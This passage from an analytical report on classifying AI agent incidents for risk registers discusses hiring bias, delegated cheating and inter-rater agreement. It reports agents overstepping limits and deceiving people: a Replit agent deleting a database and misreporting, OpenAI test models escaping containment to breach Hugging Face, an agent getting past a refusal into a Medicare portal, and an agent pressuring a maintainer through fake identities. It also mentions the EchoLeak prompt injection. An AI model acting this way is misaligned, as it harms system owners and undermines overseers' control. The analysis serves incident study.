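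The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap in the other direction. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The gender results showed a similar reversal. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the twelve other models in that test favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

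*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, also describes a preference for women as widespread among current models. But it cites earlier work in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task. A company that tested only for the bias in GovTech Singapore's example could therefore miss the one its agent has.

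A small gap can also hide many inconsistent decisions. One small Llama model gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but its gap was only 3.0 points because many of the differences cancelled out. Even the most consistent of the newer models gave different answers in 547 pairs. Some of these differences may reflect sensitivity to any change in the text rather than to race, but some applicants were still accepted or rejected because of a name. A company should therefore look at *b* and *c* separately as well as the gap.

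Gao and colleagues tested one-word answers from models without tools, so their percentages don't predict what a full hiring agent would do. Such an agent might also search for candidates, write to them and arrange interviews, and each step could introduce bias. The legal risk is already considerable. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

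The discrimination category needs one test for content and another for decisions. Content belongs in it if it attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group. An agent's decision belongs in it if changing only the person's race, sex, age or another protected characteristic would have changed the decision. This second test misses rules that seem neutral but mainly exclude one group, such as a preference for certain postcodes, so a company should also compare results between groups. Counting content and decisions separately would be sensible, because a filter that removes all the demeaning content could leave discriminatory decisions unchanged.

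### Inappropriate content

This category groups vulgar, violent and sexual material with content that promotes self-harm. GovTech Singapore's example is a customer service chatbot that responds to an innocent question with graphic violent images.

An agent's ability to act changes this category less than the others. The main difference is that an agent can spread content to more people. An agent in charge of a mailing list could send an obscene image to every customer before anyone noticed, whereas a chatbot would show it only to the person using it.

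The definition of inappropriate content includes both self-harm and vulgarity, which don't fit well together. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had endorsed his suicidal thoughts and failed to respond properly as the conversation moved towards self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility. A content team might file this case under inappropriate content, but it concerns a boy's death. As with false statements, a case goes under user safety if a particular person was at risk. Material promoting self-harm that is found in testing, before any user has seen it, can stay under inappropriate content.

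The overlap between inappropriate content and crime requires a different rule. The paper puts "encourages illegal activities" under inappropriate content and "facilitating" crime in a separate category, but doesn't explain where encouragement becomes facilitation. An agent that jokes about shoplifting encourages it only in a loose sense, while one that explains how to remove a shop's security tags gives practical help.

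A company could file a case under crime if the agent gave practical help with an offence or urged somebody to commit a particular one, and under inappropriate content if it only expressed general approval of illegal activity. The definition of inappropriate content on GovTech Singapore's website omits the phrase about illegal activities, which removes most of the overlap. Users of the paper should probably omit it too.

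The remaining material breaks an organisation's standards but doesn't endanger anyone, attack a group or help with a crime. Those standards depend on the agent's job. A detailed description of a wound may be unacceptable from a shopping assistant but necessary from an agent that helps surgeons write their notes.

### Illegal and CBRNE activities

This category covers an agent that facilitates or engages in crime or in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosives (CBRNE) activities. A chatbot that explains how to commit a fraud facilitates it, while an agent that carries out the fraud engages in it. Of the five definitions, only this one clearly separates helping with a harmful act from doing it.

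An agent can also make it easier for users to be dishonest, because they don't have to ask for anything dishonest. Köbis and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments. In the first, 597 people earned one cent for each point reported from ten private die rolls. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, while always reporting a six would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

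| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each result | About 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without telling it exactly how. The figure for the dial may exaggerate the effect, because anyone who moved it even one notch from "maximize accuracy" counted as dishonest. But many participants moved it much further, and the result barely changed when the researchers relabelled the dial.

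People who wrote instructions in ordinary language didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, about half of the human agents refused, even though complying would have earned them more, but GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it, and the most effective ones had to be specific to the task, which makes them hard to use across many tasks.

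These models are now old, and lying about dice for a few cents is much less serious than fraud. But the experiments still suggest that filters that look for criminal requests could miss crimes an agent commits while carrying out a legal one. For example, a sales manager might legally tell an agent to "maximise renewals", and the agent might then invent a cancellation fee to keep customers.

The crime category should cover cases where the agent committed a criminal offence, or gave somebody practical help or specific encouragement to commit one. To keep it from becoming too broad, it should exclude breaches of privacy or employment law that already have their own category, and lawful work with dangerous materials. For example, a mining company's agent has done nothing wrong if it orders explosives under the company's licence, even though the activity is "CBRNE-related".

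### Who suffers the harm

The name "user safety" covers only one kind of person an agent can hurt. At least four kinds of victim matter when sorting hazards, and one incident may involve several.

| Victim | How the harm reaches them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user | They rely on the agent | A patient follows advice to stop taking a medicine |
| A person the agent acts upon | The agent makes a decision about them or contacts them | A job applicant doesn't get an interview |
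| A bystander | They have no dealings with the agent | The driver of a lorry that a deluded user sets out to intercept |
| The deploying organisation | It loses money, customers or reputation | A shop's chatbot shows a customer violent images |

Two recent lawsuits involve victims who were not the user. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* describes one, brought by James Gates, who survived a poisoning in 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his wife's fears about him over hundreds of conversations and gave her practical details for the plot. OpenAI said it had banned her and given information to the police. Gates was the intended victim, but he resembles a bystander in that he had no control over the conversations.

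The second case involves harassment. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), an anonymous woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write clinical-style psychological reports about her, which he distributed to humiliate her. She says ChatGPT also deepened his delusions, so he may have been a victim too. She alleges that an automated system at OpenAI deactivated his account and that an employee restored it the next day.

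She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025. She says the company promised to act, but she heard nothing more. Whatever a court decides, her complaint illustrates a problem with counting incidents. Users can report harm through the product, but other people may have no account, no transcript and no idea which agent was involved. A company that collects reports only from its users will probably underestimate harm to everyone else.

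The simplest correction is to rename the category "personal safety" and apply the same test to anyone. The Gates case would then fit both personal safety and crime. Personal safety seems the better main category, because the first concern is whether somebody is still in danger, but the company should also mark the case as a suspected crime so that its lawyers see it. A separate field for the victim would show how often the people harmed never chose to use the agent.

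Harm to the organisation also needs its own field. The paper's definition of inappropriate content ends with "reputational harm and erosion of trust in the system", and its definition of misrepresentation ends with a loss of trust. These harms are real, but they fall on the company. If one rating covers both injury and embarrassment, an obscene message that spreads on social media could score higher than bad medical advice that nobody outside the family hears about.

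### Over-trust as a route to harm

Much of this harm depends on a person believing the agent. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable in the past. The next mistake by an agent that has been right 200 times may therefore be more dangerous than a mistake by one that is often wrong, because the user has stopped checking.

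People may also trust an agent because it agrees with them. Business Standard describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, which found that 11 AI models endorsed a user's position 49% more often than a human would. If people endorsed 40 out of 100 positions, the models would endorse about 60. Agreement from a model could make the study's 2,405 participants more convinced that they were right, and less likely to take responsibility or try to settle a disagreement.

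Business Standard notes that the research doesn't prove that this behaviour caused Wan's death. The research also concerns conversation, and people may respond differently to an agent that does their work for them. But the two kinds of over-trust could easily reinforce each other. An agent that is usually right and usually agrees with its user gives that user little reason to scrutinise its requests for approval.

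Over-trust is a cause rather than a harm, so it doesn't need a sixth safety category. Companies should record it as a cause of incidents like the one at Meta, where an employee followed an agent's inaccurate advice. This would help them decide whether to improve the agent's answers or the way people check them.

Asking a person to approve every action is only a partial solution. IMDA warns that constant approvals can cause automation bias and alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention because there are so many requests. It recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take. A low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving everything without checking.

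The rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the company usually doesn't know how many proposals are wrong. If 30 out of 1,000 are wrong, a rejection rate of 0.5% means that the reviewer missed at least 25 of them. But the same rate might also mean that the agent makes very few mistakes. To test the reviewer, the company could add a few deliberately wrong proposals, in a setting where they can do no damage, and count how many the reviewer catches.

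Explanations can help reviewers if they describe the action itself. In one of IMDA's case studies, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects, before asking for approval. An account of the agent's reasoning is less reliable. IMDA cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately explain what it did, so a persuasive account could increase trust without improving the decision.

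Even a careful reviewer may be unable to see some harms. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another of the case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people and trains them to notice when its agents misread an unusual career path. Those reviewers can catch mistakes visible in a single application, but they can't see a gap of two percentage points that way, because real applicants don't come in pairs that differ only by name. To detect such a gap, the company would have to run its own paired applications or compare results across many candidates.

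## Sorting real incidents and checking agreement

An analyst sorting a real incident usually has incomplete facts, accounts from companies with reputations to protect, and several categories that seem to fit. A fixed procedure lets two analysts who choose different labels find the step where they diverged, though it doesn't remove these difficulties.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Fix the facts. Write a dated timeline of what the agent did, and note who reported each entry. Start with the organisation that ran the agent and the one that suffered the damage, since news reports mostly repeat what those two say.
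2. Name the event in one sentence that describes only what the agent observably did. "The agent deleted the production database" is an event, while "the agent went rogue" is a theory about the cause.
3. Name each party or asset harmed, including people and organisations that never chose to use the agent.
4. Assign every category for which there is evidence of damage. Mark any other likely category as "possible" and leave it out of the totals.
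5. Choose a primary label by a written rule, so that the incident counts once.
6. Record what nobody knows yet, and who could find out.

The fifth step needs the most care. One workable rule is to put an incident under user safety if it injured someone or put them in real danger, and otherwise under the category that matches the confirmed damage that is hardest to undo. Confirmed unauthorised access with no other damage still goes under identity.

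"Hardest to undo" is easier to apply than "most serious", because analysts can judge it from facts about the damage instead of comparing a leak with an outage by instinct. They should judge it as if nobody had prepared a remedy. Otherwise a deleted database would change category when somebody found a backup. One weakness of the rule is that a trivial leak outranks a long outage, since nobody can recall a leaked file. A hospital or an airline might reasonably put outages first, but the statistics depend on everyone following the same order.

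The sixth step is to keep guesses from being recorded as facts. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) draw on years of editing that database and conclude that uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable. They describe one set of labels for technical causes of failure that separates what an analyst knows from what is only potential or likely. A company can do the same by marking each category "confirmed" or "possible".

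### Keeping demonstrations apart from real harm

The AI Incident Database counts both harm and "near harm" as incidents. A self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone is a near harm. Paeth and colleagues say that the database keeps a separate list of "issues", which are harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. They also report plans to align this list with what the OECD calls hazards.

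Agent incidents require one more status, "demonstration", because much of what people know about agents comes from researchers who try to make them misbehave. In a demonstration, an agent does something harmful in a setting where no outsider can be hurt. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, is close to a demonstration. Researchers found the weakness and reported it, and Microsoft fixed it.

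If a company counts demonstrations as incidents, its totals will mostly reflect how much testing it does. A laboratory can repeat a successful attack 300 times in an afternoon, and those runs would far outnumber ten real leaks. Demonstrations are still worth recording in a separate table, because they show what could happen next.

Whether a case counts as a real incident should depend on what the agent reached, not on what its operators intended. If an agent breaks into someone else's servers during a test, that is a real incident. Two of the four cases below began with OpenAI using its own models internally, and in both the models reached computers that belonged to someone else.

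### The Replit deletion

Sotiropoulos describes the Replit case of July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a production database for a task it had invented, then gave misleading responses.

The event is the deletion, and the harmed party is the database's owner. Data and misrepresentation both apply.

The application category is less certain. Khoo and colleagues tag deleted tables as both application and data, but they are predicting what a deletion could do, and an incident record should count only what the deletion did. The application tag therefore stays "possible" until someone shows that a program stopped working.

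The primary label is "data" because undoing a deletion requires a sound backup, while a correction can undo a false statement. The cause remains undetermined because an analyst still doesn't know why the agent invented the task.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data and did not know which model the system used.

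Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber tasks to measure their full ability. During the test, the models escaped their closed environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took them from its production database.

According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, OpenAI further disclosed in its August technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, took full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private code repositories.

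All four security categories apply:

- Data, because the agents copied internal files.
- Application, because the dataset-processing software ran code that its owner never intended it to run.
- Infrastructure, because the agents moved between clusters of servers.
- Identity, because they used stolen credentials.

Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to the police, but the crime category would add nothing to the security labels because almost every break-in is an offence.

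The primary label is "data" because Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and cancel its credentials, but it couldn't be sure of recalling a copied file.

Between 16 and 21 July, the explanation of the incident changed from an unknown attacker to an escaped test. An analyst who had sorted the case by cause would have had to sort it again, but none of the four damage labels needed to change. The recorded cause also depends on who keeps the register. Hugging Face would record an attack from outside, while OpenAI would record a failure of its own agents.

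The OECD's monitor labelled the case before OpenAI came forward. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026) lists the harm types as "Economic/Property" and "Reputational". The machine-written explanation beside them cites damage to the company's assets for the first but gives no reason for the second. An analyst following the six steps would mark reputational harm as possible until there was evidence of it.

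According to Avcioglu, OpenAI said that the incident did not affect its own customers' data. It is still unknown whether the incident affected Hugging Face's customers, a question Hugging Face had left open in July.

### Deciding where one incident ends

The Hugging Face case could be counted as one incident or several. OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter an account on each of four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report also lists an early July outage that agents caused by compromising OpenAI's internal software for distributing code packages.

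Paeth and colleagues describe similar problems with older incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to many families being falsely accused of fraud. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. Paeth and colleagues also describe a way to link repeated cases, as "variants" that have the same causes and AI systems as a known incident and produce similar harm.

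A company could treat everything that follows from one unbroken agent run as one incident and list every victim in that incident's record. By that rule, the four accounts belong to the Hugging Face case. The July outage is a separate incident, because it came earlier and OpenAI attributes the later escape to a different flaw. OpenAI also found a few accounts that its models had entered during other evaluations, and those would need their own records.

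### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the site blocked its access to some information. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Even the date of an incident needs checking. Information Age's first article puts the break-in on 18 June. Its later article, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament and puts it between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June. The later article uses Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States, so both dates are probably right. A timeline should give the time zone, because otherwise two analysts may record the same break-in as separate events.

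The parties also describe the access slightly differently. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent had reached public and non-public files and that no personal information was believed to be involved. An OpenAI spokesperson described the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI described more extensive access in its email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. As Information Age quotes the email, the model read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

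The test file matters for sorting because it means the agent changed something. The change was tiny, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had deleted anything or kept a way back in. But according to the email, the agent wrote to a government server as well as reading files, and a record based only on the press conference would leave out the writing.

The case falls under data because it involved non-public files, under identity because the agent had control that nobody had given it, and under application because the portal served a purpose its owner never intended. Infrastructure doesn't apply on the evidence available in September, when Albanese said there was no sign of a broader compromise of the agency's network. The primary label is data, because the agency can repair the portal but can't undo the fact that the files were read.

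A minister called the impact "relatively minor", and on the known facts it was. That assessment belongs in a severity field and shouldn't affect the category. If analysts left out minor leaks, the data total would depend on each analyst's idea of "minor".

The case also includes a near miss. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said at first that the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. But the tabled documents describe an unsuccessful attempt to reach non-public medical data at one of those bodies, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, shortly before the agent turned to the Medicare site. Nobody lost anything there, so the attempt isn't a realised harm, but it is still useful to record because it suggests that the agent had tried to get past one refusal before it got past another.

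### Fake identities in a British test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported runs in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. A maintainer looks after a piece of software and decides which changes to accept. By posing as several people, an agent can make its own request look like a common demand.

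If the institute simulated the maintainer, the agent deceived nobody and the case is a demonstration. If the messages reached a real person outside the test, that person is a victim and the case belongs with the other three. "Demonstration" is a sensible default for a test run until somebody identifies a victim.

The category depends on what the impostor obtained or tried to obtain. Using invented people to press someone for a decision falls under misrepresentation if the company's definition includes misleading people about who wrote a message. Identity would also apply if the agent gained control of the software as a result, so that label stays "possible". The word "identities" in the description is not enough reason to file the case under identity.

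### The four cases side by side

| Case | Status | Primary label | Other confirmed labels | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Realised harm | Data | Misrepresentation | Why the agent invented the task |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Realised harm | Data | Application, infrastructure, identity | Whether customer data was affected (open on 16 July) |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Realised harm | Data | Application, identity | Whether the agent affected other government systems (open on 24 September) |
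| AISI runs, reported August 2026 | Demonstration | Misrepresentation | None | Whether any real person was deceived |

An analyst could dispute several of these labels. "Application" in the Medicare case is probably the hardest to defend, since the portal kept working. The label fits only if it covers software that does something its owner never intended. ARC's wording allows that reading, but many people would not expect it from the name.

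### Counting one label or several

The next table counts the three realised cases in three ways. The first column uses only primary labels, the second uses every confirmed label, and the third divides each incident equally among its labels, so each of the four categories assigned to the Hugging Face incident gets a quarter.

| Category | Primary labels only | Every confirmed label | One incident shared among its labels |
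|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Application | 0 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Infrastructure | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Misrepresentation | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 3 (after rounding) |

All three incidents have data as their primary label, so counting only primary labels leaves out identity, which is a secondary label on two of them. Three incidents are far too few to draw conclusions about agents in general, but counting only primary labels would leave out secondary categories in a sample of 300 too.

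Giving incidents multiple labels can also lead to mistakes. The second column adds up to nine, so someone reading a chart of it could easily think there were nine incidents instead of three. The data label applies to all three incidents but is only three of the nine labels, so a report could give "the share of data incidents" as either 100% or 33%. The safest wording is "data was affected in three of three incidents".

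Investigators also assign more labels when they look harder. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside specialists examined the break-in of July 2026, which has four labels. If a small company had suffered the same attack and noticed only the missing files, the case would have one. A rise in labels per incident could therefore mean that agents are causing wider damage, or just that investigations have improved.

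The shared count keeps the total at three, but its decimals look more precise than they are. Adding a doubtful fifth label to the Hugging Face case would cut its contribution to the data label from 0.25 to 0.20, even though the agents copied the same files.

Changing the rule for the primary label can matter as much as allowing several labels. If a company classified each incident by what was harmed first, the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents would both count as application incidents, because the first things harmed were the dataset-processing software and the reporting portal. The totals would change from three data incidents to one data incident and two application incidents.

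The definition of an incident has a similar effect. If each victim had a separate record, the Hugging Face campaign would produce at least five, one for Hugging Face and one for each of the four other accounts. If those four accounts were classified under identity, that category would overtake data, with four records to three.

Including the demonstration would change the figures again. Data would fall from three out of three to three out of four, even though nobody's data had been affected. A company should therefore publish its counting rules with its totals, and recount earlier years whenever it changes a rule.

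For most purposes, a company can keep both kinds of count. Primary labels can show how many incidents there were and which team led the response, and the full set of labels can show how often each kind of damage occurred.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

A written rule helps only if different people apply it the same way. A company can check this by having two analysts sort the same cases independently and then comparing their labels.

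Suppose analysts A and B each sort 50 invented cases as either data or identity.

| | B says data | B says identity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says data | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A says identity | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

They agree on 20 + 15 = 35 cases, so their observed agreement is 35/50, or 0.70. Some of that agreement would happen even if neither of them read the reports. A labels 60% of the cases "data" and B labels 50% "data". If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both choose "data" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and both choose "identity" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so their agreement by chance would be 0.50.

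Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of inter-rater agreement, removes the part due to chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these analysts, κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", but these names are only conventions. The number of disagreements is more informative for a company that assigns owners by category, since 15 of the 50 cases would go to a different team depending on which analyst was on duty.

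This kappa is also imprecise because it comes from fifty cases. Its standard error is about 0.13, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.15 to 0.65. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 at the next check might be due to chance.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the cases belong to one category. Suppose two analysts both say "data" for 44 cases out of 50 and disagree on the other six, with each saying "data" for three of them. They agree on 88% of cases, but because each says "data" 94% of the time, chance alone would produce about 89% agreement, and kappa comes out slightly below zero. This doesn't prove that the analysts are incompetent, because the sample has hardly any cases that could show whether they can recognise an identity failure. A company whose incidents are mostly data leaks should deliberately include more of the rarer kinds in its test.

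If analysts can give a case several labels, the company can treat each label as a yes-or-no question and calculate a separate kappa for each category. Separate kappas also show which categories have low agreement. One overall figure could hide perfect agreement on leaks and near-random agreement on application failures.

### The MIT tracker's comparison of people and models

Few real figures exist for agreement on AI incidents. One set comes from the AI Incident Tracker, an MIT project that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool as a way to handle a growing number of reports and to reclassify old ones when a taxonomy changes. Early spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating might differ from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

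MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful check. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports of ten incidents, one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten types of harm and classified the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the risk domain and the subdomain. They used only the reports and followed the same instructions as the models.

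For severity and risk level, where the categories have an order, MIT used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. This measure wouldn't suit ARC's hazards, because "data" is no closer to "application" than to "hate speech".

The two reviewers' agreement was 0.31 for severity, which is only "fair", and 0.56 for risk level. Both were experts reading the same material, so analysts who each had to find their own facts could well agree less. The low severity score also suggests that analysts may disagree on primary labels if they choose them by asking which harm was "most serious".

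The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus label for each rating. MIT compared the ratings of eight language models with those labels. Several models matched or beat the agreement between the two reviewers on severity, domain and cause. Risk level under the AI Act was much harder, and four of the eight models scored below zero.

To improve those scores, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, although a consistent model can repeat the same mistake. On average, it gave the same answer to the same incident 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

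One reason to be cautious about these results is that they cover only ten incidents. On the taxonomies with one rating per incident, a single changed answer moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points. MIT acknowledges this and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

The clarifications also came from the same ten incidents that the researchers used to test them, so they may work less well on new cases. MIT plans to keep a separate set of incidents for later checks.

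The third reason is that the human baseline is lower than it sounds. Suppose two reviewers agree on 70% of cases and settle each of the others by adopting one reviewer's answer. The reviewers will then match the consensus on 85% of cases on average, which is the 70% they agreed on plus half of the remaining 30%. A model that matches the consensus on 70% of cases equals the reviewers' rate of agreement with each other, but is still 15 points below the average reviewer's match with the consensus. It would be fairer to compare the models with new reviewers who had no part in the consensus.

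The study doesn't cover agents as a separate group, and MIT doesn't mention them. The study's results support using a model as a second rater for news-style reports of AI failures. They don't show whether people or models can consistently sort an agent's log into ARC's nine categories, which nobody seems to have tested. The tracker's totals depend on what people submit to the database, so MIT advises treating its trends as indicative only.

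### Finding out why raters disagree

Low agreement shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify it. The analysts may have relied on different facts or read a definition differently, or one of them may have ignored a rule or never learned it. Each problem needs a different fix, so both analysts should write a sentence with every label giving the fact and the rule they relied on. Similarly, the MIT tool stores a short justification for every classification so that people can investigate its mistakes, according to Mylius.

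In the table of 50 cases, A said "data" and B said "identity" ten times, while the reverse happened only five times, so B may have a broader idea of identity. Reading those ten cases together would probably show what they have in common.

Suppose that nine of the ten involve leaked credentials that no intruder is known to have used. A rule that files such cases under data until someone uses the credentials would settle all nine. The analysts would then agree on 44 of the 50 cases, and kappa would rise to about 0.74. That figure is too optimistic because the company wrote the rule after seeing these cases. The company should test the rule on new cases before relying on it.

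If analysts keep confusing two categories that go to the same team and lead to the same controls, the company could merge them for counting instead of adding another rule. If the categories go to different teams, the company needs a clearer test or a named person who decides.

The MIT reviewers recorded their answers independently before discussing them, which is better than letting analysts discuss difficult cases before they label them. Discussing the cases first will raise agreement, but much of the rise may come from one analyst deferring to the other.

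Mylius found that commentary in the original reports also contributed to misclassification, so the tool rates severity from a structured description of the harm alone. A company could similarly give people labeling incidents the timeline without headlines such as "rogue AI".

High agreement does not guarantee correct labels. Two analysts reading Hugging Face's first announcement would probably both have recorded an unknown outside attacker. Their kappa for that answer could have been perfect, but both would have had to correct their records five days later.

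### Information that public reports leave out

Better sorting rules can't make up for facts missing from an incident report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, so they don't systematically include the information needed to explain why an agent failed. The paper identifies three kinds of information that investigators need.

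Activity logs include the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, web pages and other outside text, and the model's written reasoning and actions. System documentation covers the exact version of the model and any recent changes to it or the surrounding software. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and the tool's state before and after the incident.

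Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to show what public accounts of incidents leave out. The accounts of EchoLeak don't establish whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden command from its user's request, or recognised the command as malicious and followed it anyway. Labelling untrusted text more clearly might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

The Medicare case has the same gap. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which could mean that it treated the refusal as a prohibition and ignored it, or that it handled the refusal like any other technical error and tried another route. The damage is the same either way, so the category doesn't change, but the repair might. An investigator would need to see the message the portal sent and what the agent wrote next. Even these records may not be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can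 be misleading.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, enough to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the agents had touched. But it couldn't tell from its records who the agents' operators were or what they had asked the agents to do. OpenAI had that evidence. An organisation damaged by somebody else's agent should therefore expect to leave the cause as "unknown" until the operator cooperates.

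Logs can contain personal information and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include redacted logs, the exact model version and basic details of the tools. Developers and deployers would keep the complete records and show them to investigators on request. An ordinary company would mostly need to decide in advance which records to keep, and check that its suppliers keep them too.

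Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder, because longer storage costs more and exposes more private data if the logs leak. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. They recommend a similar default period, with longer storage for agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts. The Medicare case supports keeping some logs for longer. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, and only because it was reviewing old runs. A company that deleted all its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs of the break-in.

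## Using the categories in a risk register

An entry in a risk register describes something an agent might do, whereas an incident record describes something it has already done. The entry also includes ratings for how much the action would matter and controls to make it less likely or less damaging. Hazard categories are useful in both, but they have less effect in a register than their place in the ARC Framework suggests.

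### Building an entry

An ARC entry combines an element of the system, a failure mode and at least one hazard. In one of Khoo and colleagues' examples, a tool doesn't properly check who is asking before it carries out a privileged action. The element is the agent's tools, the failure mode is tool or resource malfunction, and the hazard is identity and access management.

GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* offers a baseline of 46 risks and 88 controls that organisations can adapt. In the draft printed with the paper, 11 risks come from an agent's components, seven from the design of the system and 28 from capabilities. The 18 component and design risks are a baseline for every agent. Capability risks apply only to agents with the relevant capability, so a team whose agent can't make payments can skip the two entries on business transactions.

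Most descriptions have the same two parts. The first begins "This risk arises when" and describes the failure, and the second begins "As a result" and describes the consequences. For unintended deletion, the consequences include lost information and operational disruption, so a reader can infer that the hazards are data and application.

The reader has to work out the hazard for each risk because the printed register lists neither hazards nor failure modes. GovTech Singapore's instructions for the online version mention descriptions, references and controls for each risk, but not hazards. If a team adds a hazard column itself, a few consequences, such as copyright infringement, will fit none of the nine categories.

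### Three levels of control

Khoo and colleagues sort controls into three levels by how critical they are:

- **Level 0 (cardinal).** Teams must adopt these as they stand. One example is logging everything that goes into and comes out of the language model.
- **Level 1 (standard).** Teams should adopt these or adapt them in a meaningful way, for example by giving each agent its own identity with no shared credentials.
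- **Level 2 (best practice).** Khoo and colleagues recommend these for high-risk systems. One is to have a separate language model extract only the required fields from an input and discard the rest.

GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework* describes an earlier arrangement, with a short list of baseline controls that an organisation could enforce everywhere and a longer list for more critical systems. Three levels give a central team finer choices, but the draft doesn't always apply them consistently. Human approval before "high-impact actions" is Level 1, while human confirmation before "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" is Level 0. Most teams would build one approval screen for both, so they should treat both as Level 0.

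GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a guide on the framework's website, recommends a "comply-or-explain" approach, in which a team can leave out a control if it gives a reason. This is hard to reconcile with the Level 0 controls, which teams must adopt as they stand. An organisation should decide in advance who, if anyone, can waive a Level 0 control.

### Ratings and the relevance threshold

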